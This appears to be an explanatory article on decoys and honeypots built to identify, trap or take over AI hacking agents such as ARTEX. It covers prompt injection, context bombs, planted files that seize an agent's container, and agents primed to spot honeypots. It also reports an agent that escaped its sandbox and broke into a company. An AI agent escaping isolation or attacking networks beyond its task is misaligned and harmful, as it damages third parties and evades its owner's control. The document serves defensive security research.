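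Hidden instructions are becoming less reliable because developers train models to reject them. In *Say Shibboleth*, Pasquini, Reworr and colleagues (2026) therefore designed decoys that identify an agent by what it must do to get something useful. One decoy offers the keys to a company's systems, but requires the visitor to name its model and write a short explanation of each request. A truthful answer identifies the model. If the answer is missing or invalid, the researchers try to identify the model from its written explanations.

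They count short sequences in the text and compare the result with writing by known models, using the same measure of similarity as the trapdoor detector. They choose the model *m* with the highest value of

cos(*f* − μ, *T*ₘ − μ),

where *f* describes the intruder's writing, *T*ₘ the typical writing of model *m*, and μ a common centre. Subtracting μ removes much of what all the models have in common, so the comparison depends on how they differ.

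The method picked the right model from 15 candidates about 90% of the time, compared with 7% for a random guess. The researchers also identified the harness, the program that connects the model to its tools, in 92% of runs with four candidates, partly by delaying a response to see when the harness timed out. When they told agents to give a false name, the names became useless for identification, but the agents' writing still helped.

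This method identifies the model and the program, which many unrelated criminals may share. It also works best on models the researchers have already studied, since the comparison always returns the nearest known model. A defender could still use the result to choose a context bomb, because different texts stopped Western and Chinese models.

### Decoys that attack the agent

Other designs try to disable the agent or reach the computer it runs on. In 2024 Pasquini and colleagues developed Mantis, which lures an agent to a decoy service and hides instructions in the replies. The instructions can send the agent into pointless work or make it give the defender control of the attacker's computer. *Cloak, Honey, Trap*, by Ayzenshteyn, Weiss and Mirsky, combines false clues that hide real assets, honeytokens meant for language models, and traps that catch an agent in a loop. Cordeiro and colleagues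 report that these defenses protected all 11 computers in the tests, mostly without hidden instructions.

In November 2026, the security company NebuSec published *ArtexPot*, which is aimed specifically at ARTEX. *ArtexPot* describes its decoys as honeypots that "hack the hacking agent back". They resemble a company's internal systems and contain files that an intruder would want to open. If ARTEX opens or runs one of these files, NebuSec can run its own code where ARTEX is working.

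@IT's *ARTEXを3分で陥落*, a Japanese account of the research, explains why this works so well. ARTEX splits an attack between several workers, which all run with full privileges in one container, a partly isolated environment on the computer. The container also holds the operator's passwords and the keys to the language models. ARTEX does not warn its workers about dangerous files, and they don't immediately share their own warnings. In one test, a worker recorded that a file was dangerous, but another worker opened it.

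Six of the decoys took over the container in 33 of 36 runs, the fastest in 27 seconds. A seventh succeeded in all eight runs, and no agent noticed during the 6 to 10 minutes that NebuSec watched. Direct prompt injection failed in all eight attempts. ArtexPot therefore depends less than Mantis does on the model following injected instructions, and more on ARTEX's unsafe handling of files.

The Danish company Baldur attacked ARTEX independently. Landymore (2026) reports in *You Know the Fearsome AI Hacker That’s Terrorizing the World Right Now?* that the agent suspected a trap but ran a planted file anyway after Baldur made the file tedious to inspect. Baldur also got ARTEX to attack the computer it was running on by giving it a web address that led back to that computer.

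David (2026) warns in *ARTEX Honeypots* that NebuSec's laboratory results do not measure the success rate for real attacks. NebuSec put the decoys on its public website on 15 November, and on 30 November it gained limited control of the visitor's environment in five sessions. Two of the visitors were running ARTEX and three were running an unidentified program. NebuSec had published its report on 28 November, so some of the visitors may have been curious readers.

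The developers of ARTEX or its many copies could remove much of this weakness by running each task in a disposable container with no keys. They would not need a better language model to do this, so ArtexPot may lose its effect sooner than decoys that only raise an alert.

### Is it lawful to strike back?

The US Computer Fraud and Abuse Act generally forbids people to access a computer without authorisation. Neither it nor Britain's Computer Misuse Act makes an exception for victims of an attack. Bills introduced in Congress in 2017 and 2019 would have allowed victims limited access to an attacker's computer, but neither passed. Pasquini and colleagues acknowledge that taking over an attacker's machine can count as "hack-back" and is therefore not generally an option for defenders.

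NebuSec could offer only a weak defence by arguing that it never entered anyone's computer, since the agent fetched the file and ran it. A criminal who hides malicious code in a free game is still liable even though the victims installed it themselves, and an attacker who steals a file has not agreed to let its owner control his computer. The argument would be somewhat stronger for a file that only damaged an intruder's copy of the stolen data, but even that might be unlawful in some countries.

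The agent's computer may also belong to somebody innocent, because attackers often work from hijacked machines. The keys in an ARTEX container may be stolen too, as in the campaign that Amazon's decoys recorded. If so, a defender who copied them would hold a third party's secrets.

AI agents sometimes break into networks without their owners intending it. Help Net Security's *ARTEX goes from pentesting tool to attacker staple in three months* (2026) describes how a security researcher's agent broke into the software company WorkOS. The agent had escaped from its isolated environment while he was testing ARTEX. If WorkOS had used ArtexPot, it might have taken over the researcher's computer, even though he never meant to attack the company.

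Most of the other traps raise fewer legal problems because they operate on the owner's own system. A defender who stores a false key or a context bomb there for an intruder to read does not enter another computer. Sending an agent back to attack its own machine, as Baldur did, is harder to classify, because the defender does not enter the machine but may cause damage. A company that wants to go further would do better to give its records to the police, who may be able to get legal authority to search the attacker's computer.

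### Will the weakness last?

Newer models seem to take the bait less often, although the evidence is thin. In the questionnaire by Prinos and colleagues, Claude Opus 4.6 took the bait 92% of the time, Opus 4.7 77% and Opus 4.8 73%. The rate fell from 82% for GPT-5.4 to 72% for GPT-5.5. But it rose from 61% for Kimi K2 Thinking to 92% for the newer Kimi K2.5. All of these models took the bait far more often than the human participants did.

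OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, the strongest model in Tracebit's October test, was also the hardest to stop. It reached an objective in 8 of 10 runs with all the traps in place, while the other six models together did so in 5 of 60. The traps still hindered Astra, whose average run took 81 minutes instead of 9 and completed 1.1 objectives instead of 2.4. Tracebit says it has found more capable models harder to deceive, a finding that goes against its commercial interest.

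Attackers can also tell an agent what to look for. Cordeiro and colleagues built an agent and gave one version a list of known signs of honeypots and a rule for interpreting them. Across 1,544 reports, that version identified 97% of honeypots, compared with 19% for the version without the list, and wrongly suspected the real service only 0.7% of the time. Both versions came across nearly the same signs, but the one without the list seldom recognised what they meant.

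This is a problem for people who run popular honeypot software, because its faults are already public. It applies less to a false password or document invented for one company, because no one has published the signs that would identify it. Better identification may also hinder the attacker if it leads the agent to treat real systems as possible decoys.

A general warning about decoys seems to make AI agents hesitate, but it may not help them tell a decoy from a real target. hrbrmstr notes that when Tracebit repeated the Tularosa experiment with AI agents, telling them that decoys might be present sharply reduced their success. In the experiments by Roh and colleagues, the instructions told every agent to distrust convenient shortcuts, but the decoys still worked.

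Developers may find it hard to train agents to avoid decoys, because an agent has to follow up uncertain clues to find a way into an unfamiliar network, and a decoy is designed to look like a promising one. Tracebit expects deception to remain useful for this reason, although it also expects its research to end up in the training data of later models.

### Honest agents that take the bait

Companies increasingly use their own AI agents, which can also fall for decoys. In one of Ghifiardi's tests, an honest agent had the correct key in its instructions but opened the debugging page, used the false key it found there and was blocked. A human employee with a working key would have little reason to try another.

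This weakens the first condition for an informative decoy. The decoy still has no legitimate use, but an honest agent may use it anyway. Take the earlier example of a company with one intrusion a month and 0.3 innocent contacts with its decoy. If AI intruders touch the decoy 80% of the time instead of 40%, precision rises from 57% to 73%. Now suppose the company's own agents carry out 6,000 tasks a month and touch the decoy once in every 10,000. That adds 0.6 false alerts, and precision falls to

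0.8 / (0.8 + 0.3 + 0.6) ≈ 47%.

The benefit of intruders being easier to fool has disappeared, even though the company's agents almost always behaved correctly. The owner could list the decoys in the agents' instructions, but an intruder who hijacked an agent might then read the list.

A context bomb could do more harm than a false alert, because it might stop an honest agent halfway through its work. Ghifiardi recommends responses that are limited and easy to reverse, such as his 15-minute block. In his cloud test, after a decoy raised an alert, the service refused the attacker's next request within about 0.3 seconds, while another client completed all 100 of its requests. At that speed, a defender can block first and investigate afterwards, as long as a mistake only briefly delays an honest agent.
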